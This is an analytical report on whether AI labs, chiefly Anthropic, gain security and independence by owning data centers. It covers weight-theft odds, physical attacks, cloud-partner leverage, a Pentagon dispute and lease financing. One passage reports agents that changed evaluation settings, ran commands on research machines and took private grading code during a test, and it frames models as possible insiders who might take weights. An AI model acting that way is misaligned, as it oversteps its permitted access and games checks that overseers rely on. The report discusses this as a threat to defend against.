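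Amazon and Google also design accelerators. A lab that wants Nvidia to change a chip has to persuade a supplier with many other customers, and FAI points out that buyers have little bargaining power because so few companies make this hardware. Amazon could design better memory isolation into a later Trainium chip and install the chip in a data hall it was building at the same time. This would still take years, but one company would be responsible for most of the items in the table above.

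A mixed staff might be safer than either company's staff alone. Suppose nobody could open a server unless an Amazon employee and an Anthropic employee were both present. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone at each company, and each company would have done its own vetting. At a site that Anthropic ran alone, both employees could have passed the same flawed vetting.

But a hyperscaler might not accept such terms. It keeps costs down by using the same procedures in many buildings and moving technicians among them, so a hall with another company's guards and escorts would be an expensive exception. The lab would also have to give its security plans to a competitor. These contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any lab has asked for such terms or received them.

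If a hyperscaler agrees to provide purpose-built protection, the lab would get both that protection and an experienced operator. Neither an ordinary cloud region nor a new leased site offers both. If the hyperscaler refuses or charges too much, the lab has a good security reason to build its own site.

### Every added site is an added copy

Anthropic still uses cloud providers alongside its own sites. It sells its leading models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic has written software that decides which work to run on which chips across these providers. This lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one provider, but every place that handles requests must have a copy of the model, and a state needs to steal only one copy.

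As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab keeps a model with three hosts, each with a 3% chance per year of losing it to a state. Assume these risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one host doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. The chance that all three keep the model safe for a year is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91.3%, so the chance of at least one theft is 8.7%. The lab then opens its own site, which has a 5% chance of losing the model because the operator is new.

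| Where the lab keeps usable copies | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Three hosts | 8.7% |
| Three hosts and its own site | 13.3% |
| Its own site only | 5% |
| One host only | 3% |

A lab's own site makes theft more likely if the lab adds it to the clouds it already uses, and less likely if the lab moves everything there. Adding even a perfectly secure site would leave the risk at 8.7%, because a state could still attack the three cloud hosts. With these numbers, keeping the model at a single hyperscaler would be safer than either option. Most of the improvement comes from having fewer copies, and ownership helps only if the lab's site is at least as secure as the best alternative.

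A lab could also delay the extra copies by keeping a new model at its own site for six months before sending it to cloud providers. The risk of theft in those months would be about 2.5%, compared with 6.9% if all four places had a copy from the start. The weights are probably worth most to a rival during this period, before competitors have caught up. But the lab would have to give up six months of cloud sales or serve all its customers from its own machines.

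A lab is also likely to have more than one site of its own. The Baltimore Star relayed a news report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases by June 2026. If a lab kept the model at 12 sites, each with an independent 1% risk of theft, the chance of theft from at least one would be 11.4%, higher than with the three hosts in the example. The same arithmetic applies to hyperscalers, since each may hold the model in many buildings.

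Some copies of a model's weights are stored outside the data halls that run it for customers. During a long training run, the lab regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let it restart after a failure. FAI describes a checkpoint as a portable copy of the model and recommends guarding the storage accordingly. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but he expected labs to move them into data centers. If a lab opens a well-guarded site without tracking down these copies, a state still has an easier target.

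### When several sites fail together

The assumption that thefts at different sites are independent is wrong. The same login may work at every site, every site may use the same accelerator with the same flaw, or a neocloud may run two of the sites with the same tools. Because of these shared weaknesses, thefts tend to happen together, which reduces the chance that at least one site fails in a given year. If the three hosts always failed together, the risk with those hosts would be 3% instead of 8.7%. If no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 9%. Adding the lab's own site raises the 3% to 5% and the 9% to 14%.

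Shared weaknesses also reduce the benefit of moving everything to the lab's own site. Suppose a state has a 2% chance per year of taking over a lab account that can read every copy, plus a separate 1% chance of theft at each of three hosts or 3% at the lab's own site. Each host's total risk is still about 3%, and the own site's is still about 5%, but the lab's overall risk is 4.9% whether it uses the three hosts or only its own site. Moving doesn't lower the risk here because much of it comes from the lab's accounts, which the lab would still use at its own site.

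States also choose their targets rather than attacking at random. A state that can mount only one serious operation will look for the weakest site, so the lab's risk will be close to that site's risk. In the example, the lab's risk would rise from 3% to 5% when the new site opened. A state with more resources could attack all four places at once and use what it learned at one, such as how the lab names its files or manages its keys, against the others.

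Nobody outside these companies knows the real percentages, and the companies probably don't know them precisely either. But a lab that expects its own site to be safer than its cloud providers should be able to say which copies it will delete when the site opens.

### Attacks on the building itself

A state that cannot steal a model may try to stop its rival from using it. Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Amazon confirmed structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the facility in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations.

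Brookings notes that attackers can take a large cluster offline without hitting the servers, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or install air defenses, but these measures are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by a swarm of cheap drones.

Location matters much more here than ownership. A lab's own campus in the Persian Gulf would be as exposed as Amazon's buildings there, and in both cases the local government might have the legal power to demand access to data. A large cloud has the advantage that customers can move work to another region. A lab that puts most of its computing on one campus gives an enemy a single target whose loss could stop its research.

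Protection against bombs can conflict with protection against theft, because a lab that fears losing its only site will want a copy of the weights somewhere else. That copy adds little risk of theft if the lab keeps it encrypted and offline, with the key in a different place, but the lab cannot use it until it finds other accelerators to run it on.

### What no building prevents

A lab employee with permission to read the weights is just as dangerous at the lab's own site as in the cloud. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs, even though Google has a strong reputation for security. Two-person approval and limited outgoing bandwidth help in either place.

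Research ideas are even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that labs use to build better models. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A state that stole the latest ideas could therefore save years of work without stealing the weights.

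These ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, so a lab cannot keep them all in one data hall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get them. Their experts considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to spy through people and to exploit weaknesses in a lab's own staff and procedures. An employee might say too much at a conference. Thiergart said a valuable secret can be a couple of lines of code, which even a connection limited to 20 kilobits per second would carry in under a second.

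The main defense that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole method and few computers contain it. At the highest levels, this could include shielded offices and limits on researchers' travel. Such rules would interfere with daily work more than a locked server hall does, because researchers make progress by talking to one another. A lab could adopt or ignore these rules whether or not it owns a data center.

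Owning the building also does not remove flaws in the accelerators inside it. If a state has found a way around the memory protection in a popular accelerator, it can use that method wherever it can reach one. A lab that buys its own machines can inspect more of them before installation, but it is unlikely to find a defect deep in a design it did not make.

Finally, an AI system inside the lab's network might take the weights or help someone else take them. Thiergart argued that labs should treat their models as a new kind of insider that may act with more autonomy than any they have dealt with. OpenAI said that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, five of its agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A fence can't stop an agent that the lab runs on its own computers. An isolated network and a cap on outgoing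 data would limit what such an agent could send out, but Thiergart and colleagues left defenses specific to misbehaving AI to a later version of their draft.

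## What power does a cloud partner have over a lab, and does ownership remove it?

A lab might want its own data center so that it depends less on its cloud partners, even if the site were no safer than a hyperscaler's. It is hard to tell whether owning one reduces this dependence, because a partner can have great power over a lab for years without using it.

### A test of independence

A cloud partner can hurt a lab by refusing to supply computing, delivering it late or charging more for it. The damage grows with the time the lab needs to find a replacement. The smaller this damage would be, the more independent the lab is of its partner, regardless of who owns the data centers.

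Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a lab would lose if a cloud partner withdrew. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $3.9 billion and $1.9 billion a month. Suppose one partner supplies 30% of this computing, all the other machines are busy, and revenue falls in proportion to the computing lost. If the partner stopped supplying it, Anthropic would lose about $1.16 billion a month in sales and save $0.56 billion in payments, a net loss of $0.6 billion a month. The total would be $1.8 billion if replacing the partner took three months and $7.2 billion if it took a year.

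The $7.2 billion a lab would lose by leaving also limits how much the partner could raise its price. The lab would be better off paying an extra $5 billion to stay. A delay is like a temporary refusal, so getting this capacity six months late would cost about $3.6 billion.

The real loss could be smaller, because a lab uses much of its computing for research and could pause some of that work to serve customers. It could also be larger, because customers who leave during a shortage may not come back.

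The time a lab would need to replace a partner's capacity therefore matters at least as much as the share of its compute that the partner supplies. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it buys from so many providers. But he distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that already has power and permits. If a lab lost a partner in 2027, a site due to open in 2028 couldn't replace any of the lost capacity until then.

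### Hold-up, and the choice between making and buying

In one version of this problem, which economists call hold-up, one party commits itself and the other then uses its lack of alternatives to extract better terms. Before a lab signs a contract, several clouds compete for its business. Once the lab has spent a year rewriting its software for one cloud's chips, leaving would mean doing that work again. If the work costs $300 million, the cloud can raise its price by nearly that much at the next renewal and still keep the customer.

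*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, measures what is at stake as the difference between an asset's value in its current use and its value in the next best one. This applies to hosts too. Anthropic could in principle threaten to leave Project Rainier, the campus Amazon built for it, but the threat is weak if another customer would soon rent the same machines at a similar price. Bargaining power therefore shifts from hosts to labs as computing goes from scarce to plentiful.

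Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, used the same problem to explain why companies make some things and buy others. Buying usually works well when many suppliers could do the job, because they compete and have experience. As an investment becomes more specific to one supplier, competition protects the buyer less and ownership becomes more attractive. But an owner has to run a business it may not understand, and it can't easily replace a department that performs badly.

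By this reasoning, a lab should try to own whatever it would find hardest to replace, which may not be the building. Many hosts can offer a data hall full of Nvidia chips. But software that Anthropic has tuned for Trainium is useful only where Amazon supplies those chips, so it would be no use in a new Texas building with different ones.

A long contract is the main alternative to ownership. If a cloud company promises a set capacity at a set price for ten years, it cannot raise the price once the lab has rewritten its software for that company's cloud. But the lab has to keep paying even if it no longer wants the capacity.

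Klein, Crawford and Alchian's best-known example shows both effects. In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, which protected Fisher's investment in specialized equipment. Demand for closed cars then grew far more than either company had expected. In the three economists' account, General Motors was stuck with a pricing formula that had become very expensive, so it bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase later disputed this history and argued that Fisher had not exploited General Motors.

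Whoever is right about Fisher, AI contracts have the weakness the story illustrates, because nobody can write exact terms for a chip that doesn't exist yet or predict demand in 2035. The companies will have to renegotiate, and the result will depend on which of them could more easily leave the deal at the time.

### Seven levers

Two documents contain most of the public evidence about what cloud partners can do to labs. One is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The report uses confidential documents to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It combines or anonymizes many details, so readers often can't tell which contract contains which term, and it does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Its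 evidence from the companies stops in September 2024.

In the other document, its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic calls its relations with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" because all three are its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there shows only that a partner could do something, not that it has done it.

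| Lever | Effect of an own site |
|---|---|
| Putting the partner's own AI first | Weakens it for work the site can hold |
| Ending the contract | Weakens it if the site has room |
| Seeing the lab's usage and plans | Weakens it |
| Exclusivity | Leaves it, and the site itself may breach the contract |
| Minimum spending | Leaves it, and adds a second bill |
| Equity stakes | Leaves it |
| Control of a marketplace | Leaves it |

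### Priority and termination

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all need computing power for their own AI products, and Anthropic warned that they could put those needs first. A contract for machines that are already running gives a lab some protection, because the partner would have to break it to take them away. The partner has much more freedom over what the contract doesn't cover, such as who gets the next generation of chips or which campus gets power first. FTC staff also raised the concern that a cloud company with a stake in one lab might limit what it supplies to others.

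Having its own site weakens a partner's power over a lab because the partner doesn't allocate the machines there. Google can't give its own Gemini models priority in a data center that Anthropic leases from someone else, although it could still be slow to deliver TPUs for that site.

The damage a partner could do by ending the contract depends mostly on how much notice it has to give. SpaceX's cloud agreement with Anthropic runs through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can cancel it, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. A partner can also decline to renew the contract when it expires. A lab with its own running site could move its most important work there if it could make room. If it leased the site, it would still have a landlord, but a 20-year lease lasts through several generations of chips, so renewal comes up much less often.

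### What the partner learns

A lab's cloud provider may know that the lab has ordered tens of thousands of extra accelerators for the spring before the lab announces anything. A competitor with this information could guess that a large training run was coming and adjust its own plans.

FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to the labs' financial data, customer usage, revenue figures and information about how the labs developed models. Some agreements may also have allowed the labs and cloud companies to place engineers in each other's offices. The staff thought cloud companies might use what they learned to build competing products.

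A lab that runs its own site can hide its daily usage and some of its expansion plans from the hyperscalers, but it still gives them information for other reasons. The partnerships included joint work on chips, and Anthropic can't help Amazon design a better Trainium chip without explaining what its models need. Amazon also knows how much Claude it sells through Bedrock. Financial secrecy matters less than it did in 2024, since a company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, which cloud partners such as Google can read.

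### Exclusivity and minimum spending

FTC staff found that some agreements gave the cloud partner exclusive or preferential treatment, and that contract terms could restrict a lab's use of other clouds. Owning a data center doesn't cancel those terms. A lab might need its partner's permission to open one, as OpenAI's long dependence on Microsoft suggests. Anthropic already runs its models on several competing clouds, so exclusivity is probably one of its smaller problems.

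A lab can also be stuck with one cloud for technical reasons. Anthropic has software that divides work among different companies' chips, and Forlini reports that it took "years of significant investment". This software may do as much for Anthropic's independence as a new data center, because it shortens the time needed to replace a cloud partner.

Minimum spending commitments are harder to escape. FTC staff found that the labs had to spend a large part of each cloud company's investment on that company's own services, which the staff called circular spending. The sums have grown since then. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In return it secured up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, so the contract also protects the lab.

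Anthropic is at risk because its costs would stay fixed if its income fell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. If revenue fell by 40% while the computing bill stayed the same, that would rise to 80 cents, before salaries and other expenses.

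Building its own data center makes this problem worse for a lab, because it still owes the cloud company the minimum it agreed to buy and now also pays for the site. If that company is Amazon, for example, the lab can move work out of Amazon's buildings without paying twice only if its total demand grows fast enough to use up its commitment. Owning is therefore a good way to add capacity when a lab is growing fast, but a poor way to get out of cloud contracts when its demand is shrinking.

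### Shares and storefronts

By early 2025, cloud companies had put more than $20 billion into the three partnerships, according to the FTC. In some cases they gained rights to be consulted or potential influence through board seats, and under the agreements they could one day buy the labs.

At Anthropic, these shares now carry little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". After the share sale, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the general votes, and a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A partner that wanted to force a decision on Anthropic would have more leverage through its cloud contract than through its shares.

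Investors can also have influence over a company that needs more money from them. Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and its April agreement added $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Anthropic can therefore refuse a bad offer for now, although Mowshowitz also puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Owning a data center doesn't change who holds a lab's shares, and a lab that has to raise money to build one may end up selling more of them.

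Lastly, cloud companies can influence a lab's sales through their marketplaces. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and FTC staff described these platforms as a path to growth for labs. A cloud company could list a new model late, recommend its own model first or demand a larger share of the revenue. Some customers would respond by buying from Anthropic directly, but a bank that keeps its data at Amazon and has spent months approving Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform, would be slow to switch. Owning a data center doesn't reduce this influence because it doesn't bring a lab customers.

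Competition authorities have done little to loosen these ties. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) called the FTC report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. That July, it concluded that competition in British cloud services was not working well and that very few customers switched providers. A lab spending billions can negotiate far better terms than most of those customers, but it also has much more to move if it switches.

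### When the pressure comes from a government

In 2026 the US government tried to use Anthropic's suppliers and customers against it. The conflict began because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

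Taken literally, this was an order to cut off most of Anthropic's computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost access to their servers and marketplaces, and any further investment from them. Chipmakers, builders and repair companies with military contracts would have faced the same choice.

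The government had no legal authority for this part of the order, and its lawyers later admitted this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the decision, had suspended the government's measures on March 26, about four weeks after the announcement. She noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban without any formal penalty by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

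The formal designation was much narrower. The legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each under a different law. Under the first law, section 3252, the defense secretary can keep a company's products out of certain national security systems, but he cannot order every defense contractor to stop doing business with the company. Amazon would have had to keep Claude out of those systems when working on them for the Pentagon, but it could have kept renting servers to Anthropic and selling Claude to banks.

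The courts have since ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain law. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

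On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

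### Would owning buildings have helped?

The narrower designation doesn't stop anyone from supplying Anthropic with computing, so owning data centers would make no difference. Hegseth's broader ban is a better test of whether ownership helps. If the ban had survived and the clouds had obeyed, a lab that owned its machines could at least have kept them running. That would have helped in the first months, when a lab without its own machines would have had to shut down its service.

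But the site would have started to deteriorate. The lab would have needed spare parts, new chips and people to repair the cooling, and many of the companies that provide these also sell to the military. A lab that leased its site, as Anthropic does with its existing ones, might also have lost the operator or the landlord.

Much of the harm also had nothing to do with computing, and a lab can't recover lost customers by owning data centers. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect.

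A government also has more direct power over a data center in its own territory. Before announcing the ban, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. A landlord or cloud company has no comparable power, and owning the site does not protect a lab from the government's.

The hyperscalers kept working with Anthropic after Lin suspended the ban. Amazon agreed to its larger investment in April, Google and the chip designer Broadcom signed a major supply deal the same month, and SpaceX, itself a large military contractor, made a deal in May. These deals therefore don't show what the companies would have done if she had let the ban stand.

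The Pentagon also feared depending on a supplier. Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, found it reasonable to worry that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses it disliked. In California, Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not change or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon could therefore keep using the version it had but needed Anthropic for the next one. Similarly, a lab that owns its accelerators can keep using them but needs its chip supplier for the next ones.

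### Why a partner might not use its power

A break with Anthropic would also hurt Amazon. It would lose a customer that has promised to spend an average of more than $10 billion a year, and damage an investment to which it has committed at least $13 billion. It would have to find other users for a great deal of Trainium capacity, and Bedrock would lose one of its main attractions. Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic too, and both use its models.

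Williamson compared arrangements like this to an exchange of hostages. Each side gives the other something it would hate to lose, which makes both sides' promises more believable. The investments that seem to give Amazon leverage over Anthropic therefore also give Amazon a reason to treat Anthropic well.

This is a good argument against expecting a sudden cutoff, but a weaker one against expecting smaller kinds of pressure. Amazon could, for example, raise its price at renewal or make Anthropic wait three months for new chips, which would cost Anthropic money without destroying Amazon's investment. Amazon could also survive losing its largest AI customer, while Anthropic might not survive going without its largest host for long. And Amazon's interests could change if its own models improved enough to replace Claude, or if it sold its shares in Anthropic.

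A lab could protect itself from a cutoff by keeping idle machines at its own site, but this is expensive. If the partner that supplies 30% of Anthropic's computing cut it off for a year, idle machines equal to a tenth of Anthropic's total would save about $4.6 billion in sales. Those machines would cost about $2.2 billion every year, so, ignoring other costs, they would pay for themselves only if the lab thought a cutoff had roughly an even chance of happening each year. Using the machines for research that the lab could pause in an emergency would be much cheaper, and a lab can do that in rented buildings as well as in its own.

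## Whom does a lab still depend on once it has its own sites?

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to tell investors where it gets its computing power. It also had to publish many of its contracts, though it blacked out chip prices and other commercial terms, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These documents describe Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for computing capacity outside the cloud providers, in enough detail to work out which companies it would still need.

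Under this plan, Anthropic commits to buildings early and chooses the chips later. Forlini reports that Anthropic's partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, while the lab pays rent.

### Who does what at Lake Mariner

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) covers five sites, and the arrangement is easiest to follow at Lake Mariner, a campus in New York state.

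| What the site needs | Who provides it | How Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power connection, permits | TeraWulf, the developer | Indirectly, through Fluidstack |
| Building | Project companies that TeraWulf set up, using $3.2 billion of loans | Indirectly, through Fluidstack |
| Daily operation | Fluidstack, which rents the building for at least ten years | Fees for space and services |
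| TPU racks | AI XPV Platform, a company created to buy and lease them | Rent over five years |
| Models and the software that serves them | Anthropic | Its own staff and research costs |

Anthropic chose the chips and controls the software that runs on them, but it depends on other companies for the infrastructure underneath. It rents its space from Fluidstack, not from the building's owner. If Fluidstack stopped paying TeraWulf's companies, Anthropic might lose the space even if it had paid its own bills on time.

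The five sites will have 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity, and developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. Three of the developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, started out mining bitcoin and already had large power connections, which are hard to get quickly. Because several developers share the work, no single landlord can delay more than part of the plan. But Fluidstack is the tenant at all five sites, so Anthropic depends on one operator for all of them.

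Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment with Fluidstack. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it, all of which other companies borrowed to pay for the buildings and the TPUs.

### Why the totals differ

Reports about Anthropic's spending give very different figures because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $482 million | Spending on property and equipment | First half of 2026 |
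| $125.2 billion | Rent for Anthropic Direct over five years, without interest | October filing |
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases, such as cloud contracts | June 30, 2026 |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not yet begun | June 30, 2026 |
| $542 to $567 billion | $417 billion of deals with providers, plus an estimate for later TPU capacity | October filing |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases | November filing |

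The $482 million is small because Anthropic buys so little itself. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months, mostly to rent other companies' machines.

The $125.2 billion is probably rent for chips. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, while Fluidstack's lease on the Lake Mariner buildings runs for at least ten. The $321.4 billion probably includes much of the chip rent.

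Forlini reached $542 to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of deals to the $125 to $150 billion that Anthropic estimates for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031 but leaves out of its table of obligations. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but that can't be right for the whole amount, because by Global Data Center Hub's figures Anthropic had only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases at the end of 2025. Anthropic must have signed most of these deals during 2026.

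The newest total, $895.4 billion, covers contracts Anthropic signed up to September 30 and some it signed afterwards. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic left the figure blank in October and filled it in a week later. Adding the other figures to this total would count many contracts twice.

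Anthropic doesn't have to pay most of this total soon, and may never have to pay some of it. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 30. Another $213.8 billion, almost a quarter of the total, is in deals that are still cancellable or depend on conditions, such as a partner finding a loan (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

### Which contracts the new sites can replace

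Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the hardest to escape. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

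These minimums come to about 31% of the $895.4 billion. The other 69% includes ordinary rental from neoclouds and other providers as well as Anthropic Direct. Anthropic isn't cutting back on the clouds. Its minimum with Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later.

Anthropic Direct is more likely to replace the computing that Anthropic rents at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this computing in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. The company plans to replace it as its dedicated sites open.

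Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first. Anthropic and SpaceX have two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX owns xAI, so replacing SpaceX would end Anthropic's dependence on a competitor, though not one of the three that Anthropic warns about most in its prospectus.

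SpaceX could give notice in early 2027, but Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional deals after September 2027, presumably because much of that capacity won't be ready sooner. If SpaceX left early, Anthropic would have to replace SpaceX's computing in a market where computing is already short.

### Who lends the money and who guarantees it

Anthropic's reported TPU lease depends on lenders. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, which repays them from Anthropic's rent. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend far more than the value of the equipment they could seize.

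Lenders had reason to be nervous because Anthropic's revenue was running at only about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. Broadcom therefore agreed to backstop $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in loans. A backstop is a promise by a stronger company to pay if a weaker one cannot.

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the platform still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The lenders with Broadcom's backing would get that money, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion they were owed. The other lenders would get nothing. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay up to its reported limit of $29 billion. Broadcom could also take over Anthropic's lease instead of having the racks sold.

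Broadcom's backstop makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the backed debt carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the unbacked debt. That saves $660 million a year on the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate. Epoch AI points out that this figure overstates the backstop's value, because the backed lenders are also repaid first.

Forkast reports preliminary plans for another $36 billion of chip-lease debt, structured the same way, which would bring Anthropic's total to $71 billion.

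Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes it fees every quarter. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. After five years, $1 billion of fees paid in notes would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. If Anthropic issued notes, Broadcom would be its chip supplier, lessor and lender, as well as the guarantor of its other chip lease.

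Google's backstop covers the buildings. If Fluidstack stops paying rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the developer's debt. The terms differ at the other sites. In June 2026, Anthropic was also exploring whether Google would guarantee leases that Anthropic signed itself, according to *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*.

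None of these promises protects Anthropic from losing its machines. They protect the people who lent money for them.

### Why Google would help a customer leave its buildings

Google has a reason to guarantee the rent on a data center that competes with its own, because it designs the TPUs inside. If Anthropic filled the building with Nvidia chips, Google would lose both the hosting and the chip business. By helping to finance a TPU site, Google gives up only the hosting, and it pays the rent only if the tenant defaults.

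In return for taking the risk at Lake Mariner, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. It also owns part of Anthropic, with its stake capped at 14.99%, so it profits if Anthropic grows, even in someone else's building. If Fluidstack failed, Google could take over the lease, which would put Anthropic back in a building that Google controls.

Broadcom's reasons are simpler, because it sells more chips. Nvidia has backed OpenAI's lease in Ohio in much the same way.

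These guarantees give Google and Broadcom influence over Anthropic's next deal, but no say in how it uses the machines as long as everyone pays their bills. A supplier has little reason to guarantee a building full of a competitor's chips, so a lab that needs a guarantor will find it easiest to use that supplier's chips. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

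Anthropic needs this help less than it did. It already had plenty of cash, and its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors notes that the companies that build for Anthropic now consider its own credit rating. If that rating is good, Anthropic should be able to borrow for a building without Google's help. Its suppliers still want close ties with it, though, and seven of them agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock at the offering price.

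A younger lab doesn't have this choice. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier labs soon, as long as established companies are willing to take on part of the risk.

### Smaller partners are weaker in both senses

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compares what Anthropic has promised to pay its partners each year with each partner's total revenue:

| Partner | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the partner's revenue |
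|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | About 2,300% |

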